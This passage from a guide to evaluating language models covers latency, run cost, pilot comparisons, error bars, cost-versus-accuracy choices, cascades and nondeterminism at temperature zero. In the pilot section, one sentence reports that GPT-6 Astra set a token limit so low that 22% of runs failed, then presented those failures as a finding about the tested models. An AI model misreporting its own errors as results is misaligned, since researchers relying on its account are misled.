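|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.1 | 49 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 5.9 | 46 | 6.6 |
| High | 36.7 | 48 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 96.5 | 47 | 9.4 |
| Maximum | 200.4 | 45 | 19.2 |

The wait gets longer because the model writes more before it answers, while output speed barely changes. Artificial Analysis calculates the last column by dividing output tokens by output speed, so the column may leave out the time an agent's tools take to run.

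A single average hides slow responses. In the earlier example of ten answers, at about 47 tokens per second, nine would take just under two minutes and the tenth would take more than twelve. Reporting only the median, just under two minutes, would leave out the much longer wait. A benchmark that reports latency should give both the median and a measure of the slowest responses, such as the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% of responses arrive.

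Slow responses also affect accuracy scores if the script stops waiting too early. Harder questions tend to need more tokens, so a two-minute timeout would mostly cut off answers to hard questions. The timeout should be long enough for the model to finish the longest answer the output limit allows.

### Latency as a result and as a nuisance

If a benchmark is meant to show that a model is fast enough for a particular use, such as a customer service line, the team must measure latency under similar conditions, with normal processing, realistic numbers of simultaneous requests and tests at different times of day. The team should also record the date, since a provider can speed up an existing model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.2.

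Response times recorded during an ordinary benchmark run are a poor guide to what users will experience. Kapoor and colleagues ran their evaluations on hundreds of machines in parallel and chose not to report latency because errors from rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send, could have added delays that ordinary users would not see. In batch mode, response times are meaningless because the provider chooses when to process each request.

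For most benchmarks, latency matters only because the team has to wait for the results, so batch mode is usually the best choice for single questions. It works poorly for agents because each step depends on the result of the previous one. A team that needs to measure both accuracy and latency can run the full benchmark in batch mode, then send a random 100 questions again at the standard price. In the worked example, this would add $42 to the $630 cost.

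Providers also sell extra speed. OpenAI replaced its Priority service with Fast mode in July 2026, advertising up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol at twice the price. Anthropic offers a similar mode for Claude Fable 5.2, also at twice the price, and does not allow it in batches. The worked example would cost $2,520 in OpenAI's Fast mode, four times its batch price. The extra speed is worth buying when testing a product that will use the fast mode or when a deadline is close, but the faster answers are no more useful for measuring accuracy.

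### How long the run will take

If the script sends requests directly, the length of the run depends on how many it keeps open at once:

length of run = calls × seconds per call ÷ simultaneous calls

At 60 seconds per call and 50 calls at a time, the 3,000 calls in the example take an hour. The provider's rate limits also set a minimum run time. OpenAI's lowest usage tier allows one million tokens per minute for GPT-6 Astra. The example uses 30 million tokens, so the run would need at least 30 minutes under that limit. At 50 calls at a time, the script uses only half a million tokens per minute, so the limit doesn't slow it down.

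However, these calls would take longer than 60 seconds. At the speeds Artificial Analysis measured, 8,000 output tokens take nearly three minutes, so the run would last about 2 hours and 50 minutes. To finish in 30 minutes, the script would need to keep about 280 calls open at once, and it should build up to that number gradually to avoid errors.

Batches have a separate limit, and an account on the lowest tier can have only 3 million tokens in the batch queue for GPT-6 Astra. The example run has 6 million input tokens, so the team would have to submit it in several parts or buy enough credit to reach the next tier, which allows 200 million.

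### What large evaluations have cost

Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. The average was less than $2 per run, but costs varied widely. They estimated that testing Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, where agents use live websites, would cost about $20,000, and decided not to do it. On the same benchmark, GPT-5 cost $171 with one scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with another, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Both the model and the scaffold changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the difference in cost.

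*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed the same leaderboard after it had grown to 242 evaluations, which cost about $46,000 in total. The table shows the cost of one evaluation of one agent.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| USACO | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| SciCode | 65 | $67 | $625 |
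| GAIA | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified, small version | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

The number of tasks is a poor guide to cost. USACO, a set of programming problems, has six times as many tasks as the small version of SWE-bench Verified but costs about a third as much. The choice of agent affects cost even more. On SWE-bench, the cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1, a factor of 400. Most of these figures cover only one attempt per task, so running each task three times would cost about three times as much.

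More recent evaluations are still expensive. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which one pass through SWE-bench Multimodal, a test of coding with images, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three leading models. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (2026) used over 42 billion tokens for more than 55,000 task runs, at an API cost of over $120,000. The study was unusually large and also developed the software for its robots, so a team testing a few models on a finished benchmark would need far less.

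The Intelligence Index is also expensive to run. According to The Decoder, a full run cost $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8 and $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, which scored only 5.7% higher. Near the top of the ranking, large differences in cost often come with small differences in score. In Artificial Analysis' September results, lowering Claude Fable 5.1 from maximum to extra high effort reduced its score from 66 to 65 and its cost per task from $3.76 to $2.72.

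Published costs per task are useful only if the tasks are the same. Artificial Analysis reported $3.76 for Fable 5.1 on 1 September and $7.63 eight days later, after changing the benchmarks in its index. Prices also change. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% three weeks after its release. If a team publishes its token counts, split into fresh input, cached input and output, others can recalculate the cost at current prices.

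When the estimate exceeds the budget, researchers can ask fewer questions. In *ReLE*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimated that a conventional evaluation of 304 models would cost about $69,000, or roughly $230 per model. They first tested each model on a small sample, then asked more questions in the areas where its results varied most. This reduced the estimated cost to $20,700, and the ranking stayed close to that of a full evaluation, with a correlation of 0.96.

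Ndzomga suggests a simpler method for evaluating agents, keeping only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. This removes 44–70% of the tasks and largely preserves the ranking, but it predicts the score on the full benchmark much less reliably. The method is therefore suitable for claiming that one agent beats another, but not that an agent solves a certain percentage of tasks. It also requires results from earlier agents, so the creators of a new benchmark cannot use it for their first evaluation.

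## Comparing candidates in a pilot and choosing

Public rankings are a quick way to shorten a list of models but a poor basis for the final choice, because a top-ranked model may still fall short on a particular job, and the order can change from one kind of work to another. Epoch AI has tested leading models on tasks from its own office, scoring them by how much of its standard for an employee's work they meet. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None met the standard, including the two that top the Epoch Capabilities Index.

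*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead at 65% in the previous round, in October. The models generally did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones, such as designing a graphic in Epoch AI's style. That round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), so even a clear gap between two models could have resulted from differences on a few tasks.

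An overall score can also hide opposite results in different subjects. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the whole index but lost by 167 to 164 on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues report that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came first overall on GDPx but did badly at software engineering. GDPx is a set of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law.

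Some of the benchmarks behind public rankings are unsuitable for choosing a model. Mantell and Stewart mention eight that Epoch AI had reviewed. It verified one, found three flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Other benchmarks have become too easy. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 small models on sorting users' requests by purpose. On SNIPS, a popular test of this skill, 32 of them scored above 80%. BLOOM-7B scored 91.4% on SNIPS but averaged about 21% across the full set of tests.

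### Running the pilot

A pilot tests every candidate on the same sample of the actual task. Suppose a team needs a model to grade 3,000 answers, and people have already graded a random 200 of them. The team runs four candidates on those 200.

| Candidate | Grades that match the human grade | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | $0.40 |
| B | 84% | $0.08 |
| C | 70% | $0.01 |
| D | 82% | $0.12 |

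The pilot costs $122 in API calls. All four candidates should get the same prompt and rubric, at the settings the team plans to use in the full run. If the team adjusts the prompt, it should do so on other answers, or the pilot will overstate how well the adjusted prompt works. The sample should be random. Ganesh and colleagues instead took the first 500 questions of most of their test sets, which is safe only if the order of the file is unrelated to difficulty or topic.

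For every answer, the script should log the question, the candidate, the result, the token counts, the cost, the response time and why the response ended. The best statistical comparison needs the result for each question, not just averages. The log also helps reveal faults in the setup. When Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra run a pilot experiment, the model set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. A count of responses that stopped at the limit would have revealed the mistake.

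A pilot can show how much the full run will cost, how long it will take and how many questions it needs, but researchers should not use accuracy in the pilot to choose which models to test.

### Standard errors and paired comparisons

If a candidate gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the uncertainty in that share is approximately:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the result to 1.96 above it. For B, the standard error is √(0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 200), or 2.6 percentage points, so its accuracy is 84%, plus or minus 5 points. The margin would be about 10 points with 50 questions and about 2 with 1,000. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains that this formula treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The interval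 therefore describes the model's accuracy on this kind of question, not only on these 200.

A leads B by 6 points. If the team treats the two results as independent, the margin of error on that difference is 6.6 points, so A and B could be equally good. But both models graded the same answers, and some answers are hard for any grader. Suppose A and B both got 14 answers wrong, A alone got another 6 wrong, and B alone got another 18 wrong. The team can subtract B's result from A's for each answer, which gives 1, 0 or −1, and calculate the standard error of those differences. This reduces the margin of error to 4.7 points, so A's lead is distinguishable from zero.

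Pairing helps whenever two models tend to find the same questions hard. In Miller's example, where the two models' scores are equally spread out and have a correlation of 0.5, it halves the variance (the square of the standard error) of the difference between them. This is the same reduction as doubling the number of questions, but it needs no extra data. Miller's paper gives the reduction as a third, but its formula and inputs give a half. Pairing can help even more. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang in which a paired analysis was several times more powerful than an unpaired one. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

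Even a paired test often cannot distinguish between good candidates. Ganesh and colleagues compared their top five models on 500 questions from MASSIVE, a set of requests to voice assistants. They used McNemar's test, which compares two models using only the questions that exactly one of them got right. None of the ten pairs differed significantly, and the smallest p-value was 0.14. The 500 questions were too few to rank the five models, which may still differ in quality. A team with a result like this can reasonably choose the cheapest of the five, unless a difference too small for the pilot to detect would still matter.

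Comparing more candidates also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Four candidates make six pairs, and if all four were equally good, six independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false difference about 26% of the time. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of about 0.8% for six pairs. A's lead over B has a p-value of about 0.02, which is low enough if the team planned only this comparison, but not if it was looking for any difference among the six pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's method to any number of models. It applies the method to six models and 1,497 questions, and concludes that claims about the models' order are sound only with both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

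The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. Miller calculated standard errors for real models with and without allowing for such clusters. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 1.34 points and the naive one 0.44, so DROP was only about as informative as 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, where 250 mathematics questions each appear in ten languages, the correct error was 1.9 times the naive one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.1 times as large, so clusters do not always matter much. A team that can run only 200 questions from a test like DROP learns more from one question on each of 200 passages than from ten questions on each of 20.

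The Python library *evalci* (2026) does paired and clustered calculations for language model evaluations. Its description attributes the threefold difference to repeated answers to the same question, but Miller's figure comes from questions that share a passage.

### More questions or more repeats

A score can vary for two reasons. A different sample of questions might have been easier or harder, and the model might have answered the same questions differently on another run. With *n* questions and *K* repeats of each, the variance of the score is:

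variance = (variance between questions + variance between repeats ÷ K) ÷ n

Adding questions reduces both the variance between questions and the variance between repeats, while adding repeats reduces only the latter. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which makes the variance between repeats twice the variance between questions. Asking each question twice reduces the total variance by a third, asking it four times reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions also halves the total variance, but takes half as many calls as asking each question four times. When more questions are available at no extra cost, adding them is always a better use of money than adding repeats.

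The difference is large on a benchmark of realistic size. Suppose two such models, again with a correlation of 0.5, answer 198 questions, as many as GPQA Diamond has. By Miller's formula, the smallest true gap that a paired test would detect 80% of the time is 12.9 points with one run and 6.8 with ten. (Miller's figures, 13.2 and 7.5, are affected by the pairing error.) Unlimited repeats would only reduce it to 5.7 points, while 1,980 different questions, asked once each, would reduce it to 4.1. Under these assumptions, detecting a gap of 3 points would take about 730 questions if there were no noise between runs, and about 3,600 with single runs.

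Repeats are worth buying when new questions are scarce or expensive. A new question for the grading pilot requires a human grade, which might cost $3, while repeating an old one requires only another call. The number of repeats that gives the lowest variance for a fixed budget follows from the same formula:

K = √((variance between repeats ÷ variance between questions) × (cost of a new question ÷ cost of a call))

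With Miller's ratio of 2, a $3 human grade and B's $0.08 per call, the result is about nine repeats. A grader whose decisions rarely change between runs needs far fewer, about three with a ratio of 0.2. The team can estimate the ratio by running part of the pilot a few times.

The team should average the repeated results for each question before calculating the standard error. If it treats 200 questions with five repeats each as 1,000 independent results, the error bar will be too narrow.

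### Estimating a score from part of a benchmark

The simplest way to reduce the number of questions is to take a random subset, which favours no model and has an error that is easy to calculate. If the team only wants to estimate the score on the full benchmark, the standard formula overstates the error, because the team already knows the results for the questions it has asked. To correct for this, it can multiply the standard error by the square root of the share of questions left out. For a model that gets about 80%, running 100 of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions gives a standard error of 2.8 percentage points instead of 4.

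More elaborate methods use the results of earlier models. Some select the questions that best represented the rest in those results, and others estimate each question's difficulty and then predict the new model's answers to questions it wasn't given. These methods can work with far fewer questions, as long as the same questions are hard for the new model as for the earlier ones. This assumption is least certain for new models and unusual tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was close to Gemini 3 Pro on Almeida and colleagues' questions in English but far behind in Portuguese, so predicting its Portuguese results from the English ones would have failed.

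A high correlation with the full ranking is weak evidence that such a method can choose between finalists. The adaptive method that Fang and colleagues used reached a correlation of 0.96 across 304 models of very different ability, but it could still put many models of similar ability in the wrong order. A better test is to remove the newest models from the old results, predict their scores and measure the error. If the typical error is larger than the gap between the candidates, the team should use a random subset.

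Subsets of medium-difficulty tasks, which Ndzomga recommends for ranking agents, exaggerate the gaps between candidates. This is another drawback in a pilot, because a choice that weighs accuracy against cost depends on the true size of those gaps.

### The Pareto frontier

Once the team has accuracy and cost figures, it can discard some candidates without deciding how much accuracy is worth. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is cheaper and more accurate, so the team can discard D. The candidates that no other candidate dominates, here A, B and C, form the Pareto frontier.

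The frontier depends on the criteria and on the accuracy of the measurements. B leads D by only 2 points. If that is the true gap, and B's and D's results are correlated about as strongly as A's and B's, about one in five 200-question pilots would put D ahead of B, and D would appear to be on the frontier. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that some are on the frontier by luck.

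This problem also affects published results. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) gives scores for APEX-Agents, the company's benchmark for agents. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6%, plus or minus 3.9 points, and Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0%, plus or minus 4.1, with 70% fewer tokens. Neither model dominates the other, because Gemini scored higher and Claude used fewer tokens. But if the margins are 95% intervals and the results are independent, Gemini's true lead could be from −1 to 10 points. If it has no lead, Gemini is not on the frontier of accuracy and token use, because Claude is at least as accurate with fewer tokens. Token use is also a poor substitute for cost, because the two models have different prices per token.

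To see how stable the frontier is, the team can draw 200 questions at random from its pilot, with replacement, and recalculate the frontier. After repeating this a thousand times, it can report how often each candidate was on the frontier. Each draw should keep all the results for a question together, because they are not independent.

A candidate on the frontier is not always a sensible choice. Suppose a fifth candidate gets 85% right at $0.30 per answer. None of the others dominates it, but the team would get 87% right at $0.24 per answer by sending a random half of the answers to A and the rest to B.

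### Floors, budgets and ratios

One way to choose among A, B and C is to take the cheapest candidate above an accuracy floor. That is B if the floor is 80%, and A, which costs five times as much, if the floor is 85%. This rule makes sense if the floor has a meaning outside the pilot, such as the rate at which two human graders agree. Otherwise, moving an arbitrary floor by one point could change the choice. The floor should also take account of the error bar, since B's interval runs from 79% to 89% and the pilot therefore does not quite establish that B is above 80%.

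Another rule is to choose the most accurate candidate within a budget. With $1,000 for 3,000 answers, or $0.33 each, a team would choose B, and with $1,200 it would choose A. This suits a team with a fixed grant that it cannot spend on anything else. If the team could spend the savings on more questions or human graders, the rule is flawed because it gives those savings no value.

A third approach is to divide accuracy by cost and take the highest ratio, which can give absurd results. Suppose one classifier has an F1 (a score that balances false alarms against misses) of 0.60 and costs $0.001 per item, while another has an F1 of 0.95 and costs $0.01. Their ratios are 600 and 95, so the worse classifier ranks higher. The ratio also ignores how serious a mistake is, whether it's a mislabelled film review or a missed cancer. And because costs can differ by a factor of 100 or more, while F1 cannot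 exceed 1, cost nearly always decides the ranking.

*Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) uses a ratio of this kind, with an extra factor that lowers the score of slow models. One task is to classify film reviews as positive or negative. DistilBERT, a small open model trained for the task, reached an F1 of 92.7% at $12.44 per million reviews, while GPT-4o reached 96.1% at $842.78. With the paper's default setting for speed, DistilBERT's score is about 81 times as high as GPT-4o's. A program that guessed at random would have an F1 of about 50%, but with DistilBERT's cost and speed it would still score more than 40 times as high as GPT-4o.

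The paper's main conclusion, that small trained models suit simple classification, doesn't depend on the ratio. In sorting news by topic, these models were more accurate, faster and cheaper than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On film reviews, GPT-4o was 1.27 points more accurate than RoBERTa, the best of the small models, but cost about $810 more per million reviews. That is about 6 cents for each mistake avoided, before counting the cost of training RoBERTa. Whether GPT-4o is worth the extra money depends on how much a mistake costs.

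### Putting a price on errors

Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, build the cost of mistakes into the choice. They recommend the candidate with the lowest expected cost per question:

expected cost = C + λ_L × L + λ_E × P(error)

*C* is the price of the call, *L* is the response time, and *P(error)* is the share of wrong answers. The price of latency, λ_L, is what the user would pay to save one second, and the price of error, λ_E, is what they would pay to avoid one mistake. The framework can also include a price for questions that a model declines to answer.

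Zellinger and Thomson criticise a related ratio, the "cost of pass", which divides cost by accuracy. Its rationale is that a model with 50% accuracy needs two attempts, on average, to get an answer right. But a model that gets a particular question wrong may keep getting it wrong, and the user may be unable to tell when an answer is right.

Ignoring latency for now, the table shows the expected cost per answer for the four graders at three prices of error.

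| Candidate | Price of error $0.10 | $1 | $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.41 | $0.50 | **$1.40** |
| B | $0.096 | **$0.24** | $1.68 |
| C | **$0.04** | $0.31 | $3.01 |
| D | $0.138 | $0.30 | $1.92 |

The best choice among A, B and C depends on how much an error costs, and D is never the best choice. B costs $0.07 more per answer than C and makes 14 fewer mistakes per 100 answers, so each mistake it avoids costs $0.07 ÷ 0.14, or $0.50. A costs $0.32 more per answer than B and makes 6 fewer mistakes per 100, so each mistake it avoids costs about $5.33. C is therefore best if an error costs less than $0.50, B if it costs between $0.50 and about $5.33, and A if it costs more.

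The pilot estimates these limits only roughly. The paired comparison put A's lead over B between about 1.3 and 10.7 points, so the switching point could be anywhere from $3 to $25. If the team thinks a wrong grade costs about $1, B is still the better choice, because the whole range is above $1. If it thinks a wrong grade costs $10, the pilot is too small to settle the choice, and more human-graded answers may be worth paying for. Using only medium-difficulty answers in the pilot would also have made the switching point look too low. If A and B differed only on the middle 40% of answers, A's lead on those would be 15 points, and the switching point would appear to be $2.13.

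Human graders can be candidates too. If they cost $3 per answer and made no mistakes, they would be the best choice whenever the price of error is above $26.

### Choosing the price of error

The price of error is the hardest number to set. Zellinger and Thomson estimate it for medical diagnosis from malpractice payouts. They take an average payout of $500,000, assume that two-thirds of lawsuits follow a real mistake, and estimate one lawsuit per 100,000 diagnoses and one mistake per 100 diagnoses. The result, $333 per mistake, is the cost to the doctor or insurer and leaves out harm to patients who never sue. Changing whose costs are counted could easily change the figure tenfold.

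The price assigned to a grader's mistakes depends on how they affect the benchmark. One wrong grade among 3,000 moves the score by 0.03 points, and random mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. A hundred wrong grades in favour of the same model would raise its score by more than 3 points and could reverse a ranking. The team should therefore check both the number and the kind of mistakes each candidate makes, and can set different prices for wrong passes and wrong fails. Zellinger and Thomson suggest repeating the calculation over a range of prices, because the best model often stays the same over much of the range. In the grading example, B is the best choice at any price from $0.50 to $5.33.

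The top score in a pilot is usually due partly to luck, so the winner's measured accuracy is probably a little too high. Before relying on B's 84% in a paper, the team should check B against a new set of human grades.

### Adding a price for latency

If candidates A, B, C and D take 120, 30, 3 and 5 seconds per answer, and the team values a minute of waiting at $0.30 (a wage of $18 an hour), the order of preference changes.

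| Candidate | Seconds per answer | Cost with latency | Best when the price of error is |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | $0.025 | below $1.00 |
| D | 5 | $0.145 | $1.00 to $4.25 |
| B | 30 | $0.23 | $4.25 to $12.83 |
| A | 120 | $1.00 | above $12.83 |

Now that response time is one of the criteria, B no longer dominates D, because D is much faster. D was never worth choosing before, but it is now the best candidate over a wide range. A is now worth choosing only if a mistake costs more than $12.83, up from $5.33.

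Latency should carry almost no weight when choosing most graders, because a script can send many requests at once and nobody waits for each answer. Latency matters more when a helper model holds up other work, for example when it plays a customer and an agent has to wait for each reply.

### When stronger models pay off

Zellinger and Thomson used their formula to compare three reasoning models with three non-reasoning models on 500 of the hardest questions in MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. The reasoning models made far fewer mistakes but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. Ignoring latency, they were the better choice on average once a mistake cost more than $0.01, according to the paper's abstract and conclusion, or $0.20, according to its detailed results. The $0.20 figure is probably safer to use because it accompanies the plotted data. The paper also gives two thresholds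 for when waiting time is priced at $10 a minute, $10 in the introduction and $100 in the results.

They conclude that people who automate meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model available. This is plausible when each mistake means redoing a task, since five minutes of work at $12 an hour costs $1, well above either figure for the threshold without latency. It is less convincing for a grader, because one wrong grade among thousands may cost only a few cents. The thresholds are based on June 2025 prices and models that have since been overtaken, so a team should use the method with its own figures.

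### Trying a cheap model first

A cascade sends every question to a cheap model, then sends only the questions which that model answered with low confidence to a stronger one. Whether this works depends on how well the cheap model's confidence predicts its mistakes.

Suppose C grades 100 answers and sends 40 of them to A. C gets 30 of the 100 wrong, and 25 of those mistakes are among the 40 it sends. A gets 7 of the 40 wrong, and C's other 5 mistakes remain in the 60 answers it kept, so the cascade makes 12 mistakes in total. It is 88% accurate and costs $0.17 per answer. Ignoring latency, it is a better choice than A, B or C alone when the price of error is between $2.25 and $11.50. If C had sent 40 answers at random, the cascade would have made about 22 mistakes at the same cost, and B alone would have been cheaper and more accurate.

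Zellinger and Thomson tested three cascades on the hardest MATH questions, with Qwen3 235B as the strong model. After the first model answered, they asked it whether its answer was correct and used the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. They chose the confidence threshold on 250 questions and tested it on another 250. When they ignored latency, the strong model alone generally did better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. When they priced waiting time at $0.50 a minute, that figure rose to $10, because a cascade can answer many questions without using the slower model.

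The cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception, beating the strong model alone in most scenarios, even at a price of error of $10,000. On its own, Llama 3.1 405B did worse than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B, but its confidence predicted its mistakes better. A team that builds a cascade should therefore choose the first model for how well its confidence predicts its mistakes, as well as for its accuracy.

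At the highest prices, this result could depend on one or two answers, because with 250 test questions, each extra mistake priced at $10,000 adds $40 to the average cost per question. Llama 3.1 405B also graded all the answers in the study, which Zellinger and Thomson acknowledge may have made its confidence look more accurate than it was. They expect the effect to be small because the grading prompt included the correct answer.

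A cascade also complicates a benchmark. This kind of confidence check needs probabilities that not every API returns. One model grades the easy answers and another grades the hard ones, so if one grader is stricter, that can look like a difference between the models under test. The benchmark also depends on two helper models instead of one, and a change to either can affect the scores.

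## Temperature, reasoning effort and answers that vary between runs

A model's scores can change with its settings, and its answers can vary between runs even when the settings stay the same. Researchers have often set the temperature to 0 to try to get the same answer every time. This never fully worked, and several recent models no longer accept a custom temperature. On those models, the most important setting is reasoning effort, which changes accuracy, cost and response time together.

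### How temperature works

Before a model writes a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

Here pᵢ is the probability of token *i*, zᵢ is its logit, *T* is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose there are only two tokens, A with a logit of 2 and B with a logit of 1.

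| Temperature | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 11.9% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

The lower the temperature, the more often the model picks the token with the highest logit. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes that token.

The log probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability. A value close to 0 means the model is nearly certain of the token. At a temperature of 1, the log probability is −0.31 for A and −1.31 for B. The log probabilities of all the tokens in an answer add up to the log probability of the whole answer. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* suggests using log probabilities to judge how confident a model is, or to see which other tokens it might have chosen. They can also help detect changes in a model.

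### Why answers differ at temperature 0

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when added to such a large number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of additions for every token, and doing them in a different order can slightly change the logits.

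These shifts matter when two tokens are almost tied. If token A's logit is 0.0005 above token B's and rounding moves the gap by 0.001 in B's favour, a model at temperature 0 switches from A to B. At temperature 1, the same shift changes A's probability by only about 0.025 percentage points. Once one token differs, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can change completely.

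Long answers have more places where a token can switch between runs. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching, about 1% of 100-token answers would change, compared with about 63% of 10,000-token answers. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer.

If a server received exactly the same set of requests twice, it would return the same answers, because the operations a language model normally uses to generate text do not depend on which part of the graphics chip (GPU) finishes first. A common explanation for answers that vary between runs is that GPUs do many calculations at once and add the results in whatever order they finish. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested this explanation in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). When a GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, the results were identical down to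 the last bit.

The server processes requests in batches, and the batch size changes with traffic. When the batch is large, each core of the chip can add up one row of numbers from start to finish. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the partial results. This is faster, but it changes the order of the additions, so the answer to one customer's question can depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. This can also happen on other kinds of chip.

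To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave the open-weight model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching.

All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Both are correct, so a grader checking his birthplace should have accepted every answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a change in wording would change a score.

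The team fixed this by rewriting the three operations in which a model adds up long lists of numbers, so that the order of the additions no longer depends on the batch size. One of these operations is attention, in which the software looks back over the earlier tokens. It normally divides them into as many parts as will keep the chip busy. The new version always uses parts of a fixed size, so 1,000 tokens become three parts of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing. With all three changes, the 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

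The fix made the model slower. In a test with a smaller model on one GPU, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. Better attention code reduced this to 42 seconds, still 62% longer than with the standard software. The team had put little effort into speed, so further work could narrow the gap.

Researchers can use this method if they run an open-weight model on their own machines. Customers of a closed model depend on the provider to change the serving software, and the provider may not want to give up the speed. The method guarantees repeatable answers on one setup, but another laboratory may get different ones because a different GPU or software version can round numbers differently.

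### What happened to seeds and fingerprints

In November 2023, OpenAI tried to make answers more repeatable by adding the system fingerprint and a "seed", a number that fixes a model's random choices. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) promised that answers would be mostly identical if the seed, the other settings and the fingerprint all matched. OpenAI expected the fingerprint to change perhaps a few times a year.

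In OpenAI's own demonstration, a seed did not guarantee identical output. Five requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same seed, a temperature of 0 and the same fingerprint produced four different texts of 72 to 113 tokens. These were more alike than five texts generated without a seed, but those used a temperature of 0.7, so the lower temperature alone could explain the greater similarity. A seed only controls random choices, and the model makes none at temperature 0.

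The fingerprint also changed much more often than OpenAI had suggested. Ristea and Mavroudis saw 37 different fingerprints for one snapshot in two months. Microsoft, which also offers the seed setting, warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint match.

OpenAI's *Create chat completion* now marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user could not find a seed setting in the newer Responses API. A new benchmark on OpenAI's models should not rely on either feature. Papers that report a fixed seed for an API model have documented their settings properly, but readers should not assume that they could reproduce the answers.

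### How much scores vary

The wording of answers varies much more than their scores. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) ran each prompt 20 or 30 times on GPT-4o mini through the API and on Llama 3.1 8B on a local machine, then divided the number of distinct texts by the number of runs.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0, reworded prompts | Temperature 0.7 |
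|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

For a prompt that ran 30 times, a ratio of 0.24 means about seven different texts. Nicholson interprets this as a different output about a quarter of the time, but the ratio cannot show how often each text appeared. One text could have appeared 24 times and the other six once each, or all seven could have been about equally common.

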